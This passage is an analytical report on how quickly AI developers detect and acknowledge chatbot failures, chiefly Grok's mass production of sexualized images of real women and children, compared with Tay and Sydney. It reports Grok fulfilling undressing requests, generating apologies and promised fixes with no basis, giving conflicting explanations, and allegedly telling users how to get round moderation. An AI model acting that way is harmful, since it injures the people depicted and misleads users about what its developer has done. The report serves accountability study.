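| Musk shares his picture, and requests surge | 31 Dec | 7 |
| News coverage and India's order (viral spread; awareness at the latest) | By 2 Jan | 9 |
| Musk's warning and X Safety's first post (acknowledgment) | 3 Jan | 10 |
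| Image creation through @grok limited to paying users | 8 or 9 Jan | 15 or 16 |
| Technical restrictions announced (fix, on X only) | 14 Jan | 21 |

The first complaints date from about 28 December, an estimate based on Ars Technica's description of nearly a week of backlash before X Safety's post. The time from first report to acknowledgment was therefore about six days, or more than seven months if the 404 Media article counts as the first report.

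Ten days from release to acknowledgment is not unusual compared with the earlier incidents, since Microsoft took eight with Sydney. But the time from acknowledgment to fix was much longer than in those incidents, at 11 days and 7 hours from Musk's warning to the announcement of 14 January. The company had already shown in July 2025 that it could switch @grok off altogether.

### Three measurements

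AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies online platforms, published the first large analysis on 5 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users, collected without filtering by content. Bouchaud used a Google vision model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old that person appeared and whether they were in minimal clothing, such as underwear or swimwear. The model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal clothing, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. About 2% of all the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

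Bouchaud gathered the images on 2 January, so the sample could not include anything that users or X had already deleted. If the worst images were deleted first, the true shares were higher. Bouchaud did not claim that the results held beyond the sample.

The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled to the full set, these counts gave estimates of 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

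These totals are less exact than they look. Sampling error is only about 1% either way for the larger total, but the figure for children rests on 101 images and could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classifier mistakes add uncertainty that these ranges don't include. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also notes that the CCDH did not look at users' requests, so the CCDH couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok had invented, or find out who had consented. The share of the three million sexualized images that were nonconsensual is therefore unknown.

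Conger and colleagues used a commercial analytics service, Tweet Binder, to count the images Grok had posted. They then ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to pick out images containing women and the other to classify those as sexual or not. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images were sexual images of women, or at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted from 31 December to 8 January.

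| | AI Forensics | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | 31 Dec to 8 Jan |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What was counted | Anyone in minimal clothing | Sexualized images of anyone, swimwear included | Sexualized images of women |
| Share of all images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

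The CCDH's total is 1.2 million higher than the newspaper's, nearly all because they counted different things. The CCDH included men and children and used a broad definition that would include Musk's picture of himself, while the newspaper counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. The CCDH's two extra days explain little of the gap, since applying the newspaper's 41% to the CCDH's 4.6 million images gives 1.9 million.

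The AI Forensics sample supports this explanation. In 81% of its images of minimal clothing, the person appeared to be a woman, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. That is close to the newspaper's 41%, although the two estimates used different models and covered mostly different days. The estimates for children differ far more, since Bouchaud's 30 images are 0.15% of the sample, against 0.5% for the CCDH. This may be partly because Bouchaud's sample ended just as demand surged and the 30 images included only girls and young women, but ages are also hard to judge from a picture. The number of sexualized images of children was probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, and the data don't support a more precise estimate.

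A fourth count was considerably lower. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had monitored @grok for 24 hours, from 5 to 6 January, and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. TechSpot reported that Oh put these at 85% of Grok's images, which implies a total of about 190,000 images a day. The newspaper's data imply an average of nearly 490,000. Either that day was unusually quiet or Oh's collection missed more than half of the images. The second seems more likely, because X's head of product said on 6 January that traffic had just reached a record.

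### The output after the acknowledgment

Unlike in the earlier incidents, it's possible here to estimate how much the chatbot produced at each stage.

For about five days, between X Safety's first post and the limit to paying users, Grok kept editing photographs for anyone who asked. The newspaper's average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day implies a million over that period. Oh's hourly count implies 0.8 million, and the CCDH's estimate, which uses a broader definition, implies 1.4 million. These totals assume an even daily rate, which is unlikely to be quite right, but even half the lowest would be 400,000 images. The company could have prevented most of these images by switching off image editing when it issued its warning.

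An earlier reaction would have made a greater difference. Of the images Grok posted from 22 December to 8 January, 93% came after Musk shared his picture on 31 December. If X had withdrawn the feature when complaints began around 28 December, there would have been no surge, but someone at the company would have had to act on a few days of complaints about a feature Musk was promoting.

Nobody has published a count of Grok's images for the days between the paid limit and the restrictions of 14 January. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, Grok was still producing over 100,000 a day, though an unknown and shrinking share were sexualized.

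### Restrictions in stages

X first allowed only paying users to make the images. Conger and colleagues date this change to 8 January, while most other accounts, including the CCDH's, say 9 January, perhaps because it came late in the day. The limit reduced the number of images considerably, but subscribers could still digitally undress people. Engadget complained that X had turned the problem into a premium feature. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the company's reason for the limit was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool.

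On 14 January, X Safety announced that the @grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. X would also block users from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear where such images are illegal. The ID in the announcement's link decodes to a posting time of 2:56 pm PST, shortly before 11 pm in London.

X seems to have started the fix before X Safety announced it. AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January the share of images showing minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%, and those two days were nearly over in Europe when X Safety posted. According to Kapoor, the European Commission had also taken note of additional measures before the announcement. The sharp drop on X may therefore have come a day or more before the date usually given for the fix. Alternatively, paying users may have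 asked for different things, although that alone would hardly account for so large a fall.

The fix did not extend to Grok's separate app and website, which still produced realistic nude images of real people, according to 15 January reports by Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge cited in Harrison Dupré's timeline. Wired and AI Forensics had reported on 7 January that the website made far more explicit material than @grok did. On 8 January the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) that its analysts had found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13. Users of a dark web forum had boasted about the images, which had apparently been made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator.

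There were gaps on X as well. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that @grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would produce leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In early February Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described such material as still available. So 14 January can serve as the fix date for the @grok account, where the behaviour dropped sharply, but no date can be given for Grok as a whole.

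Stopping new images also did not remove those already posted. Of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January, 12 days after X Safety said it removes such material. Even after X took down a post, anyone with the direct address of its image could still open the image.

### Misuse or design?

The company and Musk have consistently blamed users. In mid-January Musk wrote on X that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts leads to something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". xAI's terms of service make users responsible for what Grok generates for them. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

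The company was renamed again in October, and by November it was called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its latest statement, as summarized in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026), said that people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards. The company also said that it had moved quickly to strengthen those safeguards, and that it now screens every request before generating an image and every image afterwards.

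Critics blame the feature itself. AI Forensics argued that the system had worked as intended, because Grok complied with simple, direct requests and users had nothing to circumvent. Virginia's lawyers went further in their complaint, calling the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", meant to attract users to a chatbot that was lagging behind its rivals. Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied X's legal duties in Europe, wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that the guardrails had been removed or never built. Vergnolle also cited internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

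Some evidence supports the company's account. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites another 404 Media article, from January 2026, about a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly broke through Grok's restrictions. Grok also had some limits during the surge. Reuters counted 102 public requests for such edits in ten minutes on 2 January and found that Grok had complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more. In some of the partial cases, it put the person in underwear but went no further.

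Evasion can't explain millions of images, though. The requests that AI Forensics collected were in plain language, and Grok fulfilled them. The share of such images fell by more than four-fifths within two weeks, which suggests that X could control the behaviour once it decided to. Users who made illegal images may well deserve prosecution, but that doesn't settle whether the company should have let Grok make them. Musk's claim that the company fixes bugs immediately is hard to reconcile with the 11 days between the first warning and the restrictions.

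It is less certain that the company wanted the abuse. Indicator counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's user numbers and features. The posts are consistent with Virginia's claim of a deliberate strategy, but equally with Musk promoting a popular feature and not taking the complaints seriously. If Virginia is right, the company did not regard the behaviour as a fault, so the 11 days are a poor measure of how fast it could find and repair one.

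### Investigations and lawsuits

No regulator had reached a final decision by early December 2026. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as open but narrower. Ofcom is now focusing on whether X met its duties to protect people from illegal content. It has set aside the duties on children's access to pornography without making findings. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and aims to publish another update by the end of 2026.

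The European Commission is still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and argued that they should have, because Grok is part of X's service or closely tied to it. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A separate European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok much sooner, on 10 and 11 January, before X restricted the edits for everyone.

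In the United States, California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, a few hours before X Safety's post. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safety and are seeking penalties and court orders to stop the practices. Their complaints allege that Grok can still produce such images and tells users how to get around its moderation, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The city of Baltimore had filed a similar consumer-protection suit in March, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

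More than a dozen private lawsuits are also pending. Women filed a proposed class action in California on 23 January, and a federal judge refused on 28 September to pause the case or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over images of her, at least one of which Grok had made from a photograph taken when she was 14. xAI then sued her, claiming that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York, and on 20 October a Texas judge allowed its case to continue (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). In Britain, the member of Parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualized images of her, and the company argues in its defence that obviously fictitious content cannot breach anyone's privacy.

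## What counts as detection and as acknowledgment

"Detection" can refer to at least five events: a user notices the failure, a user complains about it in public, a complaint reaches the company, someone there who can change the product understands it, or the company decides that the behaviour is a fault rather than intended behaviour. All five could happen within an hour, but in Sydney's case the first and the last were about twelve weeks apart. "Acknowledgment" is nearly as ambiguous, since it can mean an email to a reporter, a post by an employee or a long apology. Grok has also generated apologies of its own.

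### Five definitions of detection

The earliest point that could count as detection is when a user notices that something is wrong. A chat log could prove this if the user reacted during the conversation, but most such moments go unrecorded. This definition also misses failures that users can't see, such as two names missing from a list. It is hard to apply to Tay, because the 4chan users who enjoyed its offensive replies noticed the behaviour but didn't consider it a fault.

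A public report is much easier to date, since a timestamped post or an archived page is enough. Counting only public reports leaves out private complaints and posts that have since disappeared. It can also be hard to decide which failure a complaint describes. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Upgraded AI Is Spewing Antisemitic Propaganda*, around 6 July 2025 users objected to Grok's replies about Hollywood and to its claim that Donald Trump's budget cuts were to blame for the deadly floods in Texas. The second complaint, that the cuts hadn't taken effect yet, was about a factual error rather than the antisemitism for which xAI later apologized.

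Under a stricter definition, the report has to enter the company's own channel. A support ticket, a post on the company's forum or a letter from a regulator would prove that it did, though none of them shows that anybody read the complaint. The definition also misses faults that the company's own monitoring finds first. It is hard to apply to Grok because xAI owns X. KEYT reported that the civil rights researcher Will Stancil posted screenshots on X and Bluesky in July 2025, after Grok had written violent rape narratives about him. Only the screenshots on X were on the company's own platform. If every post on X counted as a submission to xAI, nearly all public complaints about Grok would qualify, so it seems better to require that the user tagged the company or pressed a report button.

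Awareness, as defined at the start, requires that someone with power to act knows of the failure. An internal message would prove it, and so would an action that makes sense only if somebody knew, such as a shutdown. This definition excludes any period when the company could have known but didn't. It is also hard to apply to the February 2025 incident, in which Grok ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump. Fortune (2025) quotes Babuschkin's explanation that an employee had made a change "that they thought would help". That employee knew what the instruction said and evidently had the power to edit it, so the definition, taken literally, would mean that xAI was aware from the moment of release.

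The last definition avoids that result by requiring the company to treat the behaviour as a failure. A rollback or a statement that the behaviour was unintended would prove that it did. But this lets the company decide what counts, because behaviour it defends is never "detected". Morrow and Eadicicco report in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that Grok's violent posts in July 2025 began after xAI had adjusted it to give more "politically incorrect" answers. An employee who read the weekend's replies about Hollywood might have concluded that the adjustment was working. NPR reported that Grok answered criticism with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy", but that was generated text and doesn't show what anyone at xAI thought.

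One way to identify a failure without needing the developer's agreement is to compare the chatbot's behaviour with what the company has promised. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that a malfunction can be either a function that does not perform as intended or a failure to meet the performance stated in the system's technical documentation. The system has to meet that stated performance under reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. By this standard, users' provocation of Tay or Grok would not by itself excuse the replies. The judgement would still depend on how much the developer had written down.

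### The lags under each definition

The table gives the time from each kind of detection to the acknowledgment dates used so far. A negative figure means the acknowledgment came first.

| Incident | User notices | Public report | Company's channel | Someone with power understands | Company treats it as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | 9.3–26.6 h | 9.3–13.3 h | Unknown | 6.5–26.6 h | 6.5–26.6 h |
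| Sydney, February preview only | 3–8 days | 3 days | Unknown | 0–8 days | 0–8 days |
| Sydney, including the Indian test | At least 84 days | 84 days | 84 days | 0–8 days | 0–8 days |
| Grok, February 2025 | Unknown | Under 48 h | Unknown | Under 48 h | Under 48 h |
| Grok, May 2025 | 27.1–38.9 h | 27.1–38.9 h | 18–38.9 h | 27.1–38.9 h | 27.1–38.9 h |
| Grok, July 2025, from the code change | 1–17 h | 1–17 h | Unknown | 4–16 h | 1–16 h |
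| Grok, July 2025, including the weekend | At least 40 h | At least 40 h | Unknown | At least 4 h | At least 1 h |
| Grok's image editing, from December 2025 | 6–10 days | 6–9 days | 1–10 days | 1–10 days | −11 to −5 days |
| Grok, March 2026 | At least 10 h | At least 10 h | At least 10 h | At least 10 h | Unknown |

Several entries rest on a single piece of evidence. For May 2025, the only known message to xAI came from a reporter. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* says the outlet asked the company for an explanation, apparently on the day of the replies, and got no response. The Sydney figures for understanding rest on Parakhin's tweets, which imply that no one who could have delayed the launch had heard of the hostility beforehand. The March 2026 figures depend on Sky News' report that X was already investigating on 8 March.

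The row for Grok's image editing counts six days from when complaints are known to have accumulated to the acknowledgment. PPC Land dates the first documented images of minors to 25 December, three days before those complaints, so the gap could be nine days. The row leaves out 404 Media's May 2025 article about Grok undressing women. Counting from that article would add more than seven months.

Very few rankings stay the same when the definition changes, but Microsoft acknowledged Tay's failure faster than xAI acknowledged the "white genocide" replies under all four definitions that can be applied to both. Microsoft took at most 26.6 hours, even counting from Tay's release, while xAI took at least 27.1 hours after removing the instruction. The difference was therefore at least half an hour, and probably much larger.

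xAI was also faster in July 2025 than in May under the same four definitions, but only if the July failure began with the code change. If the weekend's antisemitic replies count as part of it, July becomes slower when measured from the first public report. Measured from the moment someone at xAI understood, it becomes impossible to rank.

Whether Sydney or Grok's image editing has the shorter lag depends on the definition of detection. Microsoft took three days to acknowledge Sydney's failures if we count from the first public report from the February preview, compared with six to nine days for Grok's image editing. If we count from when a complaint entered the company's channel, Microsoft took 84 days, by far the longest lag in the table. If we count from when each company understood the failure, the two ranges overlap almost completely.

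The figures for image editing are negative, which would mean that the company acknowledged the failure before detecting it, and that is hardly possible. The company warned users on 3 January 2026, first restricted the feature five or six days later, and announced technical limits only 11 days after the warning. Either the company acted late on a problem it already regarded as its own, or its warning did not really acknowledge a failure.

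### Is an unread complaint detection?

The 84 days for Sydney start with a complaint that a support representative answered but did not understand. Many complaints get less attention than that, and whether they count as detection matters for any company that receives more complaints than it reads.

The argument for counting unread reports as detection is that the organization held the information. A company that opens a forum or puts a report button in its product has invited complaints and decided how many people to employ to read them. If detection required a reader, the company could improve its record by employing fewer readers. Such a channel can also stay open after the company stops handling submissions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, describe how xAI's machine-written encyclopedia stopped processing edits without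 an announcement. Someone who submitted a correction there in May had every reason to think that xAI had received it.

The counterargument is that nobody who could act knew about the failure, and a company can't be hiding a failure that no one there has understood. A large company's forum fills up with complaints about forgotten passwords, misunderstandings and faults that no one can reproduce. After a scandal, it's usually possible to find one post among them that looks prophetic, but before the scandal it looked like the rest. A problem is easier to recognize when many people report it. On 4 August 2026, users of Downdetector, a site that collects reports of outages, filed up to 1,605 reports about Grok against a usual level of four, according to Notebookcheck's *Grok is currently down for thousands of users*. An engineer could see that something was wrong without reading any of them, whereas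 a single complaint about a rude chatbot gives no such warning.

It seems best to treat an unread complaint as a report but not as detection. The report-to-acknowledgment lag still starts when the complaint arrives, so the company can't shorten it by ignoring the complaint. Accusing the company of knowing and staying silent requires evidence that somebody with the power to act understood the complaint. But if a company stops reading complaints on purpose, it has chosen not to know, and it would be reasonable to treat the complaint's arrival as detection too.

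### Which statements count as an acknowledgment?

Microsoft first commented on Tay in an email to Business Insider. Such an email becomes a public statement when the reporter publishes it, which may be minutes or hours after the company sends it. If the reporter only paraphrases the email and names no one, as with X's apparent confirmation to Sky News in March 2026, it is little more than evidence that the company knew about the failure.

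An employee's post can count as acknowledgment. Babuschkin was xAI's head of engineering when he confirmed the February 2025 change, and he gave details that only the company could have known. But rank alone doesn't make a post reliable. Parakhin was also a senior executive, and his tweet that nobody had complained about Sydney was wrong. A junior engineer who explained a fault in detail might be a better source than either, but the company could disown the post. It would therefore be safer to use the date when the company confirmed the post or visibly acted on it.

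Musk's posts show why the content of a statement matters. With his laughing emoji of 2 January 2026, he showed that he had seen the image-editing trend but conceded nothing. In his warning the next day, he conceded that people could use Grok to make illegal content, so the warning serves as the acknowledgment in the table, but he blamed users. In July 2025, however, he described a defect in the product when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If an acknowledgment has to concede a defect, the earliest candidate for the image editing is the announcement of 14 January, and the acknowledgment lag rises from 10 days to 21.

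A formal post-mortem, in which the company explains the cause, is the most informative kind of statement and usually the slowest. Ijaz, in *Grok Meltdown*, credited xAI's detailed apology of July 2025 with settling the backlash, which the brief statement four days earlier had not done. Counting only such explanations would reverse the order of Tay and the "white genocide" replies. xAI's first statement in May 2025 was also its explanation and took 38.9 hours, while Microsoft took 40 to 60 hours to publish Lee's apology.

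The acknowledgment lag should still end at the first statement, because users need a warning more urgently than an explanation of the cause. But a company that quickly issues one vague sentence will look better by this measure than one that spends another day finding out what happened, so the time to an explanation is worth recording separately.

### Apologies generated by the chatbot

Grok's apology for an image generated on 28 December 2025 had many features of a real acknowledgment. PPC Land, which dates the apology to the same day, reports that it expressed deep regret for the picture, which showed two girls, aged about 12 to 14, in sexualized clothing. The text described "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs. Counting it would put the company's acknowledgment four days after it announced the editing feature, instead of ten.

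But Grok wrote the apology because a user called cholent_liker had prompted it to, and xAI said nothing in its own name. The promised repairs did not follow promptly either, as the first restriction on the feature came 11 or 12 days later. A language model can write a convincing apology without access to what engineers are doing, because it has learned from its training text how companies apologize.

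A chatbot's admission does not commit the company to anything, because the chatbot may write the opposite when the next user asks a different question. After X briefly suspended the @grok account on 11 August 2025, Grok gave users several conflicting reasons, including a glitch that had produced hateful posts. Futurism's *Grok Me This* adds that Grok sometimes suggested that users' screenshots of the suspended account were fabricated.

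In August 2026 a generated reply from the Grok account seems to have been taken for a statement by xAI. Users of Grok Lite, a version on the web, had begun receiving strings of unrelated words. One user who asked for a PDF received several paragraphs beginning "match it without your and they two for planets". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) dates the reports to Wednesday 19 August at the earliest, while TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* dates the first ones, on Reddit, to the start of that week. On Thursday a post from the Grok account called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch", apologized and recommended starting a new chat. It also said that xAI's status page showed every Grok service fully operational, with no incidents.

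The American Bazaar presented this as a statement from the company, as did the OECD's database of AI incidents. The summary in the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) says that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug. That summary is labeled as AI-generated, so one AI system may have recorded another's reply as a company's admission. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* treated the words as the chatbot's own and compared asking it about its faults to "asking a dog to do math".

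Gizmodo's reading is more likely. The account was replying to one user's complaint, and it cited the status page as an outsider would, adding nothing that only xAI could know. Its advice to refresh the page was not very reliable, since some users said the gibberish continued afterwards. xAI's first statement of July 2025 also appeared on the Grok account, but it announced measures that only the company could take. TecnoAndroid found no explanation from xAI beyond the reply, and by Friday the complaints had faded. On this evidence xAI never acknowledged the failure, so the incident has no acknowledgment lag and is not in the table.

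The clean status page doesn't prove that xAI was unaware. Such pages mainly track whether a service responds, so a chatbot that answers every question with nonsense can still appear to be working. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that when Grok stopped responding altogether two weeks later, the status page did list an outage, which lasted three and a half hours from 6:30 am Pacific time on 3 September. The company also apologized from its own account and named the data centre where the trouble had started.

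### Detection and acknowledgment in software operations

Engineers who run online services also time their incidents, but they use "acknowledge" in a different sense. Time to detect runs from the start of a fault until an alarm goes off or someone notices it. Time to acknowledge runs from the alarm until an engineer on duty takes responsibility for handling it, usually by pressing a button. A company could therefore acknowledge every alarm within five minutes without telling customers or the public.

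The measure is still useful for chatbots because it isolates the stage at which Gupta's complaint about Sydney stalled. The complaint was on Microsoft's forum, but no one who could act on it had taken responsibility for it. Automatic alarms go off when error rates or response times cross a set limit. An insult causes no error or delay, so someone has to design a check for insults before there can be an alarm to acknowledge.

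Public incident logs can hide how long a company took to detect a failure. Pingoru's *Degraded performance of Grok 4.6* (2026) reproduces a log from the coding tool Cursor, which had trouble with that model on 25 August 2026. At 14:54 UTC, Cursor posted that it was investigating. It had found the cause by 15:29 and declared the incident over at 17:36. Pingoru also lists 14:54 as the start of the incident. A fault is unlikely to begin in the same minute that the company announces it, so the log appears to use the first public notice as the start. Timing chatbot failures this way would make every acknowledgment lag zero.

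### Legal deadlines and what starts them

Laws on AI incidents set deadlines for reporting to a government, but they use different words for the event that starts the reporting period. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days after the provider "becomes aware" of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. They must report sooner if they have already established that the system probably caused the harm. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, but its definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), don't include "discover".

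New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more precise. It gives developers 72 hours, counted either from determining that an incident has occurred or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The first trigger resembles the definition of detection in which the company judges the behaviour to be a failure. The second prevents a company from postponing its deadline by avoiding that judgment. It might even apply when a support representative read the facts but missed their significance, if a court treated the company as knowing what the representative had learned.

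Older reporting laws can be vaguer still. A California rule for hospitals, reproduced by CounselStack, requires them to report events such as surgery on the wrong body part within five days after the event "has been detected", without specifying who must detect it. This matters less in an operating theatre, where hospital staff are present, than it would for a chatbot, because the developer's staff are absent from almost every conversation.

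SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Commission had expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*. Since Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until then.

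None of the incidents in the table would have had to be reported under the American laws, even if those laws had been in force throughout. xAI was certainly within SB 53's reach during the image-editing surge. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* names it as one of only two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, the other being OpenAI. But a critical safety incident means one of four things:

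- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

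New York uses the same four categories. Threatening a user, praising Hitler and undressing people in photographs fall outside all of them.

The European definition is broader. A serious incident includes infringing obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this wording is still in the Act after the July changes. Millions of sexualized images of real people might well qualify, but the restriction to high-risk systems is an obstacle. The Commission's draft guidance gives examples of such systems, including software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or identifies faces. A general-purpose chatbot does not normally belong in that category.

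A separate duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office is more promising. It applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and took effect in August 2025, too late for Grok's failures in May and July of that year. It could in principle cover the image editing, but models already on the market when it took effect have until August 2027 to comply, and xAI would have had to accept that the model behind the feature was powerful enough to be covered.

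The EU's new ban on tools for undressing people, which applies from 2 December 2026, most closely fits the image-editing case. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires providers whose systems can foreseeably produce such material to have safeguards that correct "observed or reported misuse". A user's report can therefore create a duty to act even if the company's own monitoring has found nothing. For depictions of adults, the ban covers only realistic images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and excludes partial nudity that reveals neither. Much of what Grok posted in January showed people in underwear or swimwear, which the ban would usually not cover. Sexual abuse material involving children is banned separately.

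Article 73 also bars a provider from investigating an incident in ways that alter the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. The draft guidance treats configuration changes and modified logs as possible alterations. A developer that wanted to rewrite a system prompt within hours, as xAI did in May 2025, might have to notify a regulator first. This would better protect the evidence, but it would delay the fix if the notice were slow to prepare.

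A company could meet any of these deadlines without making a public statement. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. The 15-day limit is also long compared with the response times in these incidents. As far as the dates can be reconstructed, no company in the table took more than ten days to make a public statement once someone with the power to act had understood the failure.

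## How waitlists and limited rollouts change who is exposed

A chatbot that misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000 will do so about 200 times a day if a million people each have two conversations a day with it, but only twice a day if 10,000 people do. How long a developer takes to acknowledge a failure therefore depends partly on how many people it has let in, and a developer that limits access may take longer to learn what is wrong with its chatbot.

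### A model of the first report

Suppose that N people use a chatbot and have c conversations each per day, that a share p of those conversations fail, and that users report a share r of the failures. There are then N·c·p failures a day and N·c·p·r reports. If conversations fail independently of one another, three averages follow:

- The first report arrives 1/(N·c·p·r) days after release.
- The chatbot fails 1/r times up to and including the failure that somebody reports.
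- If the developer needs D days after that report to stop the behaviour, the chatbot fails another N·c·p·D times.

The second average doesn't depend on N, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six, however fast you roll. More users only make the failures happen sooner. The third is found by multiplying. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same rule to turn a measured failure rate into an expected number of failures, and shows how the result changes if "failure" includes gibberish as well as harmful replies.

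In this example, c = 2, p = 1/10,000, r = 1/50 and D = 3. Only p has much evidence behind it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced unwanted content in ChatGPT. The rates included 3.7 per 100,000 replies for self-harm and 110.2 for sexual content. The example's p is equal to 10 per 100,000, but it is a rate per conversation rather than per reply.

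| | 10,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 2 | 200 |
| Mean time to the first report | 25 days | 6 hours |
| Failures up to the first report | About 50 | About 50 |
| Failures during the three-day response | 6 | 600 |
| Mean time from release to fix | 28 days | 3¼ days |
| Total failures | About 56 | About 650 |

The time from release to fix is almost nine times as long in the small rollout, but there are less than a tenth as many failures. Ranking the two developers by lag alone would place the one that did less harm below the other.

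With these values, a rollout to about 83,000 users would have as many failures before the first report as after it. In a smaller rollout, most failures happen before anyone reports one, so the developer gains most by making reporting easier, while in a larger rollout most happen while the developer is responding. Doubling the share of failures that users report would prevent 25 failures whether the chatbot has 10,000 users or a million. Cutting the response time from three days to one would prevent four failures among 10,000 users and 400 among a million.

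The time to the first report varies widely around these averages. With 10,000 users, the first report arrives within 17 days half the time, but takes more than 75 days one time in twenty. A two-week trial of that size would have a 57% chance of ending without a report, although the chatbot would have failed about 28 times.

### Growing rollouts and unusual testers

Few developers keep N fixed. Suppose one runs that two-week trial with 10,000 people, then opens the chatbot to a million if nobody has reported a failure. If somebody has, it fixes the fault before opening. The expected number of failures during the response is about 345, compared with 600 for a developer that opened to everybody at once. Lengthening the trial to 75 days would reduce that number to about 36. A short trial helps less than the absence of reports might suggest, because more than half the time it ends before the first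 report.

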